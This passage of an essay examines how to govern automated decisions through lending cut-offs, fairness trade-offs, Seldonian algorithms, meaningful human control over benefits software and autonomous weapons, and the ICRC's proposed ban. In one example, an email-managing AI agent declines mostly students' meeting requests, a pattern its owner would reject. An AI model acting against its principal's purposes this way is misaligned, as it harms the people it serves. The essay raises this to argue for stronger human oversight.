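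Leveson therefore treats safety as an emergent property, which comes from how a system's parts interact. The Finnish refusal fits this description. The provider's system added up the points correctly and the lender applied its criteria correctly, so anyone looking for a broken part would have found none.

### One hazard in a lending system

The method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), begins with a list of losses, which can involve anything of value that a stakeholder considers unacceptable to lose. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted it to AI through case studies of a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an insulin injector and image generators. They count any violation of something a stakeholder values as a loss, so unfair treatment qualifies as well as injury. A lender might list four losses: someone who would have repaid goes without a loan,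 a borrower takes on a debt they can't repay, the lender loses money, and an applicant gets worse treatment because of their sex or language.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. For example, the lending system might refuse applicants when it has no evidence about their own ability to repay. Often this does little damage because another lender says yes. In the worst case, every other lender relies on the same score and the applicant can't borrow anywhere. The lender can't control its competitors, just as the operator of a nuclear plant can't control the wind, so the hazard includes only what the lender can prevent.

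Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the lender must not refuse anyone without evidence about that person's ability to repay. A second constraint is that if the lender does refuse someone without such evidence, it must detect and correct the refusal before the applicant loses the purchase. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution at this stage because doing so can lead designers to overlook better ones.

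The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. The financial regulator is at the top, followed by the lender's managers, the credit software and the individual application. Instructions go down and feedback comes up. Even a rough sketch shows that the feedback is seriously flawed, because managers get plenty of it about bad approvals but almost none about bad refusals, apart from complaints. The lender eventually learns whether an approved borrower repays, but it never sees what a refused applicant would have done.

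The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions, meaning instructions that lead to the hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas say that there are only four ways for this to happen:

| What goes wrong | Example in the lending system |
|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | The software doesn't ask for the applicant's income when the file contains none |
| An action occurs in the wrong context | The software refuses someone with no defaults and an unknown income |
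| An action comes too early, too late or out of order | The software refuses before the applicant's payslips arrive |
| An action stops too soon or lasts too long | A block on new applications continues after the applicant has sent the missing evidence |

Finally, the analyst asks why each of these might happen. Managers may believe that the score measures how people pay their bills, when it partly measures where they live. Leveson and Thomas call such a belief a process model, and a wrong one can lead sensible people to give harmful instructions. Complaints may also go to a customer service desk that has no contact with whoever sets the cut-off.

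These explanations lead to three requirements. The provider must disclose what goes into the score, complaints about refusals must reach the managers, and the lender must approve a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off to see how many repay. None of these requirements adds a moral rule to the scorecard, and only the last directly changes any lending decision.

Leveson and Thomas report that when their method, STPA, was compared with older ones, it found every cause that the others found and many more, at much lower cost. But *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software built on machine learning, calls it labour-intensive and dependent on experts. Practitioners interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) liked starting from stakeholders and losses but found it hard to draw a control structure for a machine-learning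 model. Social scientists and ethicists in the same study wanted more guidance on values at the first step. This request was reasonable, because STPA lets stakeholders rank their losses but doesn't tell them how much of one loss to accept in order to avoid another, which a lender has to decide whenever it sets a cut-off.

### Where to set the cut-off

Suppose a lender gains 1,000 from each loan that a borrower repays and loses 9,000 on each default. Let *g* be the gain, *L* the loss and *p* the applicant's risk of default. The lender expects to profit from the loan if

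(1 − *p*) × *g* > *p* × *L*

Rearranging this gives the highest risk worth taking:

*p* < *g* / (*g* + *L*) = 1,000 / 10,000 = 10%

Now suppose that a refusal does 1,000 of harm, *h*, to an applicant who would have repaid. The chance that the applicant is such a person is 1 − *p*, so approving the loan avoids an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *h*. Adding this to the left-hand side gives (1 − *p*) × (*g* + *h*) > *p* × *L*, and the cut-off becomes

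*p* < (*g* + *h*) / (*g* + *h* + *L*) = 2,000 / 11,000 = 18.2%

An applicant with a 15% risk falls between the two cut-offs. The lender can expect to gain 850 and lose 1,350 on this loan, a net loss of 500. Refusing the loan would cause the applicant an expected harm of 850, so lending is better by 350 overall, but the lender bears the loss. A lender that cares only about profit will not adopt the higher cut-off unless a law requires it or somebody covers that loss. The random sample of approvals has the same problem, since 100 loans at this level of risk would cost the lender about 50,000.

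The answer also depends on which harms people count. In the model from *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), a refusal doesn't affect the applicant's credit score, though a simple change would count wrongful refusals as a harm. Defaults hurt borrowers too. If each default does the borrower 2,000 of harm, the cut-off falls from 18.2% to 15.4% (2,000 / 13,000). If the harm is 9,000, the cut-off falls to 10%, the same as the profit-seeking lender's. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, argue that no way of valuing outcomes is acceptable to everyone, and that promoting one as correct is a political act.

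The formula can also be used to work out the values that a threshold implies. If the munition's match value is a true probability, a threshold of 0.90 accepts up to a 10% chance of attacking the wrong vehicle. That makes sense only if killing a farmer on a tractor is nine times as bad as destroying a tank is good. A threshold of 0.97 raises that ratio to about 32. The staff who chose the threshold may never have considered the ratio it implies.

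### When fairness targets conflict

A single cut-off does not show how the errors fall on different groups. Suppose a lender assesses two groups of 1,000 applicants, with default rates of 10% and 20%. In both groups, it refuses 60% of the people who would default, and half of those it refuses would have defaulted. It therefore refuses 60 of the 900 people in the first group who would have repaid (about 7%), and 120 of the 800 in the second (15%).

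| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Would repay | 900 | 800 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 60 | 120 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 60 | 120 |
| Share of good payers refused | 6.7% | 15.0% |

The lender's refusals are equally accurate in both groups, and it catches the same share of defaulters in each. But among applicants who would have repaid, it is more than twice as likely to refuse those in group B as those in group A.

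Correcting this inequality creates another. To lower the share of good payers it refuses in group B to 6.7%, the lender can refuse only about 53 of them. If it still refuses 120 defaulters in that group, 69% of its refusals there are correct, compared with 50% in group A. If it instead keeps half of its refusals in group B correct, it can refuse only 53 defaulters there, which is 27% of them instead of 60%.

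The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why this happens. Let *p* now be the default rate of a group, *v* the share of refusals that are correct and *c* the share of defaulters caught. Then

share of good payers refused = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *c*

If *v* and *c* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the result must also differ, unless the lender makes no wrongful refusals or catches no defaulters. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem for risk scores. Unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal default rates, a score can't be accurate within each group while also giving good payers the same average score in both groups and defaulters the same average score in both.

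These results apply to human loan officers as much as to software, so they are no reason to prefer one to the other. They mean that "keep the harms acceptable" is not enough of an instruction, because someone has to say which inequality matters most. Better information makes that choice less painful. If better information made 75% of refusals correct in both groups, with the same share of defaulters caught, the lender would refuse 2.2% of good payers in group A and 5% in group B. Asking applicants about their income might improve fairness more than debating which measure of it to use.

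The errors can also build up over time. According to *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, more wrongful refusals in one group tend to widen the disparity between groups, and nobody can foresee the effect of a fairness rule without carefully modeling its later consequences.

### Algorithms that can return no solution

Once people have chosen a limit, they need some assurance that a trained model will respect it. In 2019, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a type of learning algorithm that they named Seldonian, after a character in Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure of harm, written so that zero or less is acceptable, and a maximum probability δ of breaking the limit. The designer must then build an algorithm that satisfies

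Pr(harm of the returned model ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

A common design works in three steps:

1. The algorithm divides the data into two parts.
2. It uses one part to choose a candidate model that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test.
3. It uses the other part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's harm, at the required level of confidence. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

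Suppose a lender wants 95% confidence that it will refuse no more than 10% of good payers. It tests a candidate model on 400 known good payers, and the model refuses 28, or 7%. Hoeffding's inequality, a conservative statistical bound, puts the true rate at no more than 13.1%, which is above the limit, so the algorithm returns no solution. With 2,000 good payers and the same refusal rate, the bound falls to 9.7% and the model passes. Student's t-test gives a bound of 9.1% with only the original 400 people, but it assumes the average follows a normal distribution, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on such assumptions quasi-Seldonian.

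Researchers tested the method on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between men's and women's average errors within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% probability. The researchers also set five definitions of fairness as limits, one at a time, and only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced them all.

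Another experiment adjusted insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes. The standard algorithm had a penalty for low blood sugar in its objective, yet it often proposed changes that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements after one to five months of data. This supports enforcing a safety limit as a constraint instead of a penalty, since other goals can outweigh a penalty and bad estimates can make it ineffective.

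*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) describes a method that stops after one failed test, so that a user can't keep trying models until one passes. If each unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing, on average one in twenty will pass by luck.

It is less clear what to do after "no solution found". A doctor can keep the current insulin dose, but a lender would presumably keep its old scorecard, which may itself discriminate. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) assume that returning no solution is safe and leave the next step to the practitioner. They applied the method to three small language models, with a test for harmful answers. Another model, trained on human judgments, scored the harm, so the guarantee covers harm only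 as that model measures it.

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) extends the guarantee to a decision's long-term effects, with lending as one intended use. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes another extension, by Chandak and colleagues, to environments that change over time. Lenders would need something similar, because a model that passed its test in a boom may fail in a recession.

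*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more gradual alternative to passing or failing a model. The method starts with a safe old policy and a new one that performs better but may be dangerous. The user sets a limit on expected harm, and the method uses data from the old policy to calculate how much more likely the new policy may make any action than the old policy does. The system then rejects some of the new policy's proposals to stay within that bound. The user can tighten or loosen the limit without retraining either policy.

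They tested the method on medical questions and molecule design, among other tasks, but not on loans. If a lender's old scorecard never approved anyone below its cut-off, the lender would still have no evidence about what would happen if it did, so the method couldn't let a new scorecard approve those applicants either.

Thomas and colleagues say their framework doesn't give machines human values or prevent harms the user never thought of. For example, someone has to notice that mother tongue matters before an algorithm can limit its effect.

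### Good totals and wronged individuals

Most of these limits apply to averages or totals, which can look good even when some people are seriously wronged. Card and Smith point out that adding up people's welfare treats two situations as equal if the totals match, however unequally that welfare is distributed. Two lenders might each refuse 60 of the 900 good payers in group A. At one, the errors fall at random, so every good payer has a 6.7% chance of refusal. The other always refuses the same 60 people, because they live in a thinly populated district. Both lenders would get the same result on a test that measures the share of good payers refused. Anyone who believes in side constraints will say that the second lender wrongs those 60 people, and that the benefits to everyone else don't make up for it.

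Supporters of outcome control can answer that a limit on individual risk can also be a design requirement. The rule might be that no applicant who would repay may face more than a 10% chance of refusal. Only the first lender meets this rule. Card and Smith similarly describe moral restrictions as constraints on which policies a decision-maker may choose. The designer first removes every policy that breaks the constraint, then picks the best of the rest. A limit on individual risk also fits Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's example of a drunk driver, who imposes an unacceptable risk on other people whatever he gains by getting home.

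The answer is good, but it makes the designer's job harder. A person's risk depends on how the designer describes them. The 60 people have a 6.7% chance of refusal if they are described only as members of group A, and someone has to check the results by district to see that all 60 are certain to be refused. Limiting each person's risk also doesn't limit the total harm. A munition that exposes each of 10,000 people along a road to a 1-in-1,000 risk of death can be expected to kill ten of them, so its designers also need a limit on total deaths.

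Some people object to the reason for a decision, however small the risk. A lender that considers applicants' sex might raise a man's chance of refusal by only two percentage points, well within any sensible limit, and he could still object to the use of his sex. The designer can meet this objection by requiring the lender to ignore sex, which is as easy to specify as any other requirement. But in Finland this requirement came from discrimination law, not from a calculation of outcomes, and the lender's own economic reasoning favored using sex.

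## The case for keeping accountable people in control

Supporters of "meaningful human control" think something is wrong when nobody in a benefits agency or an army can answer for a particular refusal or death, even if the organisation keeps its total harms within a limit. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. According to Wood (2026), Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined it when he called on the British government to regulate these weapons, though diplomats have since turned to "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Moyes's phrase spread to medicine, cars and hiring, but Liu and Xu (2025) note in *Human-controllable AI* that it still has no universally accepted definition.

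In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) made an influential attempt to explain what such control requires. They begin by observing that putting a person in the process doesn't give that person control, because the person may affect only a part that hardly matters or may not know what the machine can do.

### Guidance control

Their account adapts Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility for everyday actions, which holds that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. Guidance control requires that the mental process that led to the action be receptive and reactive to reasons, the two abilities of a moral agent, in a wide enough range of circumstances.

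The process must also be the person's own, which brainwashing would prevent. People can make even an odd process their own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, for example, has chosen to rely on chance and is still responsible for the result.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that such a process needn't take place within one person's mind. A commander, her staff, the targeting software and the munition may together form the process by which she acts, and the two requirements then apply to the whole process. The theory can be extended this way because it doesn't base responsibility on a special human power to act free of ordinary causes. Handing part of a decision to a machine therefore doesn't automatically end anyone's responsibility.

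### Tracking

The requirement to respond to reasons becomes the tracking condition, under which the whole system, including its people, must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose rain stops a tennis final and the broadcaster shows last year's instead. A fan who thinks he is watching this year's final sees Federer serving for the match, switches off and concludes that Federer has won. Federer then wins this year's final too. The fan's belief is true and well founded, but he would have held it even if Federer had lost, so Nozick denies that it was knowledge.

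Software can also be right by accident. One program learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies without a mistake, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

Meaningful human control requires a system's behavior to change with both the facts and people's reasons. A munition would have to hold off if its apparent target were a tractor, and stop its attack if the commander's reasons changed because the two sides had agreed to a ceasefire. A munition that circles for two hours with nobody able to recall it will not stop for the ceasefire, and it may well attack the tractor.

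A benefits system might use software that stops a person's housing benefit in any month when their wages exceed a limit. Suppose a claimant is usually paid on the first of the month, but 1 June is a Sunday, so the employer pays on Friday, 30 May. The software counts two months' wages in May and stops the benefit. The limit exists because people with enough to live on don't need the money, but this claimant is no richer than in April. The software was responding to payment dates rather than need.

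### Tracing

The ownership requirement becomes the tracing condition. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Philosophers trace a drunk driver's responsibility back to the decision to drink. With complex machines, responsibility may trace back to someone other than the operator. A pilot whose aircraft has automatic collision avoidance ought to check before flying that the system will let her do what she should in an emergency. She can't inspect everything herself, so the engineers must make that check possible. If they didn't, they may be responsible for a crash.

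At the benefits agency, the contractor's programmers may know that the software adds up wages by payment date but think the agency is responsible for the consequences. The officials may accept that they answer to claimants but wrongly believe that the software measures monthly earnings. As a result, no one both understands the software and accepts responsibility for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it. They count this as a responsibility gap, even though no one intended any misuse.

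A claimant whose payments stop may never learn why. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) call this a public accountability gap. Public agencies have a duty to explain their decisions, but decision software moves discretion to technical specialists, often in private companies, whose work the public can't easily examine.

### A button that fails and a launch that passes

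Suppose the army adds an operator to the munition. When the match value passes 0.90, a light comes on and she has four seconds to press a button. She presses it every time. She is in the loop, and the munition wouldn't attack without her. But her screen doesn't show the shape and nobody has told her the error rate, so she responds to a tractor the same way she responds to a tank. Adding her does nothing to improve tracking, and she can't be the person tracing requires.

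Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, warns of a similar decline in the oversight of drone swarms for disaster response. The duty to oversee can be reduced to answering a prompt on a dashboard. The operator remains formally responsible but loses any practical chance to object, and tends to be blamed as the person nearest the machine.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy armoured vehicles that stand empty overnight in a fenced depot. Her staff have watched it for several nights and seen nobody enter after dark. She has trained with the munition, knows how often it mistakes one vehicle for another, and accepts that she will answer for the result. She limits it to the area of the depot and to ten minutes at two in the morning. Nobody watches it dive or could call it back.

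There is a good case that this launch passes. The place and hour rule out most reasons against an attack, such as the presence of farmers or surrendering crews, and she would not have launched if her staff had seen people sleeping there. The ten minutes matter because a weapon that nobody can recall can't respond to changes after launch, such as a ceasefire at five past two.

Asaro and others insist that an operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. The legal scholar Roorda holds that NATO's existing targeting procedures can give enough control without such a decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that the operator's decision isn't required, but not that the procedures are enough, because a rule that commanders must assess a weapon doesn't ensure that they can. Commanders would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can operate lawfully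 in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that commanders could make these judgments, and thought that the robots of that time could not track the relevant reasons in an unstructured setting.

Wood is more confident, arguing that limits people set before launch are a form of control and that a weapon that stays within them extends its user's will. Wood also thinks some definitions of meaningful human control amount to a ban on autonomous weapons, because they rule out ever using one autonomously.

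### From conditions to design requirements

Neither condition specifies what an engineer should build. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) derived four properties from the two conditions, using self-driving cars and automated hiring as examples. All four properties would have helped the claimant who received two wages in May.

One is an explicit domain of use. Makers of self-driving cars already specify the roads and weather in which the automation may drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to also specify where a system *ought* to operate, and to build in barriers that keep it there, like the software that stops a pilot from flying an aircraft outside its safe limits. The agency might let its software approve any claim but not let it stop payments to anyone with irregular wages. Moral boundaries will remain unclear, so people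 have to be able to decide when to depart from them and whether to use the system at all.

People and software also need compatible models of the task and of each other's limits. In hiring, the employer and the applicant may mean different things by "teamwork", and the algorithm may measure something else. At the agency, the word "income" causes similar confusion. A caseworker can spot the problem in seconds if the screen lists both payment dates, but not if it shows only "over limit".

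A third property is that the people in charge should have at least as much ability to control the system as authority over it, and at least as much authority as responsibility. Suppose one caseworker has to confirm 400 stopped payments in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day. She has full authority to reverse any of them but only 67 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the 400 cases need 100 hours, or 14 caseworkers. An agency that employs only one has made her responsible for decisions she is not able to check properly. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make the same point about a manager who merely signs off an algorithm's hiring recommendations.

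Finally, the machine's actions and people's decisions should be linked in both directions. Whoever makes a morally important decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and anyone looking into a bad result should be able to find the decisions behind it. The agency could record which official approved the rule on payment dates and attach that record to every stopped claim. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that this requirement may demand more than the original tracing condition.

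Designers can also change a system's surroundings so that fewer hard cases reach it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. The agency could ask employers to report the period each wage covers.

### Oversight before the machine acts

If nobody has time to check each decision, people can do more of the oversight beforehand. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for AI agents that carry out long series of actions. In their example, an agent manages a research group leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. The leader would object to this pattern but could not see it from any single refusal.

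Baum and colleagues draw on a distinction between proximal reasons, which are close to a single action, and distal reasons, such as long-term plans and the commitments that come with a job. A system can respond perfectly to the first kind and ignore the second. They therefore ask the person in charge to write a "normative agenda" before the system starts. It sets out the purposes of the work, what the system may and may not do, the considerations that matter when the rules don't settle a case, and when the system must hand over to a person. Afterwards, the person in charge checks the record for patterns and revises the agenda.

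A benefits agency could do much of this. Its agenda might require the software to pass a claim to a caseworker whenever a month's wages are nearly double the previous month's. A yearly inspection might show that most of the stopped payments went to people whose employers pay on irregular dates. The general considerations are harder to transfer, because a simple wage check can't take them into account. The agency would have to turn them into rules and conditions for handing claims over, or leave them to its staff.

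Baum and colleagues set three conditions for this to work. The agenda must be able to express reasons and exceptions, people must be able to compare the machine's record with it, and changes must take effect quickly. They say organisations should postpone using any high-risk system that can't meet these conditions. They also admit that agendas and inspection records can give the appearance of control when nobody is exercising it.

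### Whose reasons?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a system should track. They could be those of users, designers or legislators. A self-driving car, for instance, should follow the traffic laws rather than its driver's private interpretation of them. Leaving this open has an awkward result when a commander uses a weapon for military advantage, knowing that it can't comply with the laws of war. They say the weapon is under meaningful human control because it does what she wants for the reasons she has. They consider control necessary for a system to be good, but not sufficient.

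Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that the tracking condition must concern *normative* reasons, the facts that count in favour of an action, rather than *motivating* reasons, the beliefs and desires that lead someone to act. A woman who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry has a motivating reason. If it isn't going to rain, she has no normative reason to take it. Fischer and Ravizza's theory depends on the normative kind, since a drug addict has plenty of motives but lacks the ability to act on the good reasons for stopping. On this reading, the commander's weapon fails the tracking condition. That seems the better verdict, because tracing already explains why the commander is to blame.

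But relying on normative reasons can leave it unclear who is responsible. According to classical utilitarianism, a moral reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else who could act on it. The programmer, the caseworker and the minister would then all have the same reason not to leave a claimant without rent money. Even if the system tracks that reason perfectly, the tracking can't identify which of them is responsible, although supporters of the framework had expected it to help with that.

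Veluwenkamp sees three ways for supporters to avoid this problem. They could deny that reasons are shared in this way, which would conflict with many moral theories. They could return to motives and lose the link with theories of individual responsibility. Or they could use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, which Veluwenkamp prefers.

One of Wood's examples suggests that whether a system responds to the right reasons is a separate question from who must answer for it. A man sets his office thermostat, forgetting that a colleague coming to a meeting has a medical condition and will fall ill in a cold room. The thermostat doesn't respond to this moral reason, but it is plainly under the man's control, and he is responsible for the failure.

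Baum and colleagues try to keep the two together by appealing to roles. Even if everyone has some reason to protect confidential work, that reason is on the research leader's agenda because of her position, so it counts as hers. This is convincing for one person with one agent. But they acknowledge that their account doesn't yet cover cases where several people share the oversight or where an institution is in charge, and both are usually true in benefits agencies and armies.

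### How much tracking is enough?

No real system responds correctly every time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people will have to set a reasonable threshold, which will vary with the setting. For example, a care robot should be more responsive to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. They don't say how to set the threshold. Baum and colleagues borrow the idea of a control gap, but this only replaces this question with that of what level of risk is acceptable, which supporters of outcome control haven't settled either.

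Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a different difficulty. Tracking requires a system to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the balance, but sometimes the reasons don't favour any one option. Suppose a housing office has one emergency flat and two families who need it. One has a sick child, and the other has been sleeping in a car for months. An official may reasonably think neither claim is stronger. Software with fixed weights will rank the families anyway, and the ranking will make it look as though one family's claim really is stronger.

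Kozlovski argues that such cases also pose a problem for tracing. An official who chooses a family herself can at least say the choice was hers and defend it, but if she follows the ranking, she may have no decisive reason to give the other family and no choice of her own to defend. A sensible handover rule would send near-ties like this to a person before the software ranks them.

### Does control matter apart from safety?

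Two hypothetical agencies each stop 2 in every 100 payments by mistake and correct their mistakes equally fast. Only one has an official who understands the rule and must explain it to any claimant who asks. If safety were all that mattered, the two agencies would be equally good.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give several reasons to prefer the first. People who can always escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm, and victims are less likely to get compensation. A supporter of outcome control can accept both points and count these effects as harms. The other reason is harder to accommodate in this way. They think that giving one another reasons is part of having meaningful social relations, so a claimant who gets no answer has lost something besides compensation.

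Veluwenkamp adds that this kind of control would matter even if responsibility gaps didn't exist, because it should ensure that the right person has the control that responsibility requires. The benefits agency may always have somebody to blame, but unless roles are assigned deliberately, that person could easily be the caseworker with 67 seconds per file instead of the official who approved the rule.

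Accountability and safety can also conflict. A ship might sink if a sailor had to approve each shot at an incoming missile. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can avoid the conflict in that case because tracking and tracing don't require such approval, but they can't always avoid it. Errors might rise from 2 in 100 to 3 if officials could override the benefits software. A supporter of human control would then have to say whether having someone to answer for each decision was worth the extra error, which the tracking and tracing conditions don't settle.

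## The case against delegating some decisions at all

Opponents of delegation hold that a few decisions, above all the decision to kill, need a moral agent even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. They can accept that the commander who launches a munition is responsible for what it does, but they object that nobody capable of moral judgement decided to kill the particular person who died. They have several arguments for this view, and a reply that defeats one may not answer another.

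### Moral judgement and written rules

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, thought the widespread aversion to autonomous weapons was sound but the philosophical arguments for it were often weak, and they offered two of their own. They had in mind narrow weapons, which might choose targets skilfully but couldn't play chess or diagnose an illness.

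Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) lays out the premises of the first argument, which is about whether anyone can codify moral judgement:

1. An autonomous weapon would have to replicate human moral judgement.
2. Engineers program robots with step-by-step instructions, so they would have to reduce that judgement to an exhaustive list of principles.
3. No such list is possible.

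Some philosophers accept the third premise because they doubt that there are any useful moral principles. Purves and colleagues don't need to share that doubt, since philosophers who believe in principles also think that people need judgement to apply them. John Stuart Mill held that every rule of conduct has exceptions. W. D. Ross thought that a person with conflicting duties could only study the situation and form an opinion about which duty mattered more.

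*Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) argues that engineers would first have to choose a moral theory. Kant's ethics, utilitarianism and the just war tradition would set very different limits on what a weapon may do.

The second premise now looks dated, because a network trained on examples may respond to patterns that nobody has put into words. Purves and colleagues also make the deeper claim that moral judgement takes abilities no robot can have, such as moral imagination or the ability to perceive a fact *as* a moral consideration. But a machine might lack these abilities and still give the same answers as a good person. Engineers can test whether it does, at least where people agree on the right answers. So this argument is mainly a prediction that machines will make moral mistakes, and a good enough record would refute it.

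Robert Sparrow holds that ethics is "personal in a way that science is not" (quoted in Susienka, *Bearing the Moral Weight*, 2026). He thinks the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life history of the person who makes it. A chemical measurement is equally good whether a chemist or an instrument reports it, but a family deciding whether to stop their father's treatment may be helped by advice from a nurse who once made that decision for her own mother, and not at all by the same advice from a machine. This objection applies even if the machine makes no mistakes, and it is separate from Sparrow's 2007 argument that nobody would be left to blame for a machine's crimes.

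If Sparrow is right, a machine's moral verdict can lack the authority of a wise person's even when the wording is identical. This is a serious problem for a machine that gives moral advice, but a smaller one for a credit scorecard, because applicants don't rely on a loan officer's life history when they accept a refusal.

### Acting for the right reasons

In their second argument, Purves and colleagues suppose that the weapon picks exactly the targets a good soldier would pick. They compare it with a racist soldier, who fights because he hates the enemy's race, and with a sociopathic soldier, who isn't moved by moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, even if he attacked only lawful targets.

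Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon resembles a sociopath in that it can do the right thing, but never because it is right. On the accounts of reasons they discuss, acting for a reason requires an attitude, such as believing that a fact counts in favour of the action, and they deny that a machine can have such attitudes. Their view has a long history in the ethics of war, where Augustine discussed right intention. It also fits how people judge police officers, whose motives matter even when they are carrying out official duties.

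Purves and colleagues' objection to autonomous weapons is weaker than a side constraint. They say there is always a strong reason not to use the weapons, but other reasons can outweigh it, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

### Dignity

A person's dignity is the worth they have simply as a person, which others must respect. Those who appeal to dignity in this debate say it matters how someone is killed, and by what process, as well as whether they are killed.

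Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told diplomats in 2016 that letting machines decide when to use force against people reduces those people to objects. He said the targets become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons", and that the weapons can't consider whether there is another way out (quoted in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, 2018). Peter Asaro had argued in 2012, from the rights to life and due process, that a person must determine whether each use of lethal force is legitimate, and that nobody may delegate this decision to an automated process.

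ICRC (2021) adds that a person can show restraint where the law doesn't demand it. A sniper may decide not to shoot an enemy soldier who is washing at a stream, even though shooting him would be lawful. A weapon that fires at anyone who matches its target profile will shoot him. Its designers could add an exception for soldiers who are washing, but they can't list every situation in which a person might show mercy.

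Sharkey (2018) names several critics of the appeal to dignity. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins concede that opponents of autonomous weapons have struggled to explain why it matters whether a machine or a person kills a combatant. They ask whether the same worries apply to long-distance weapons that people guide. For example, an artillery crew may never see the people it kills, and nobody targeted by a bomb gets a chance to surrender.

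There seems to be no difference for the person being shelled. The argument is more convincing as a claim that the people doing the killing owe it to the target to decide that his death is necessary. An artillery crew and its officers can at least decide that shelling a particular place is necessary.

### The Red Cross's proposed ban

*World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reports that the ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict all others.

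The ICRC's December 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know what it will strike, so she has to be sure in advance that every strike it could make would be lawful. She can't be sure if nobody can understand, predict and explain the weapon's effects, as with weapons that keep learning after launch and some kinds of swarm. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind. Supporters of outcome control could accept all of this, and a more predictable weapon would meet the objection.

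The ban on targeting people has a legal ground and an ethical one. The legal ground is that no target profile can capture who is protected from attack:

- A civilian who steals weapons from a military base is a lawful target if he is doing it to help the enemy, but not if he wants them for personal gain.
- Some states treat a white flag as surrender, and others treat it as a request to talk.
- To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it.

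A person's legal status can also change within seconds, as when a soldier surrenders, long after a commander has activated an autonomous weapon. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such a weapon against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. This argument is close to the one that nobody can codify moral judgement, and it has the same weakness, because the risk would shrink if a machine could reliably recognise surrender.

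The position paper says these weapons are also ethically unacceptable, but it leaves the reasons to the ICRC's 2018 and 2021 papers, which are about human agency, moral responsibility and dignity. The user of an autonomous weapon chooses only a description of the target. If someone dies, the cause is that the target matched the description, but there may be no reason anyone could give for killing that person in those circumstances. The ICRC says explicitly that predictability doesn't resolve these concerns, because a weapon could attack combatants very reliably and still raise them.

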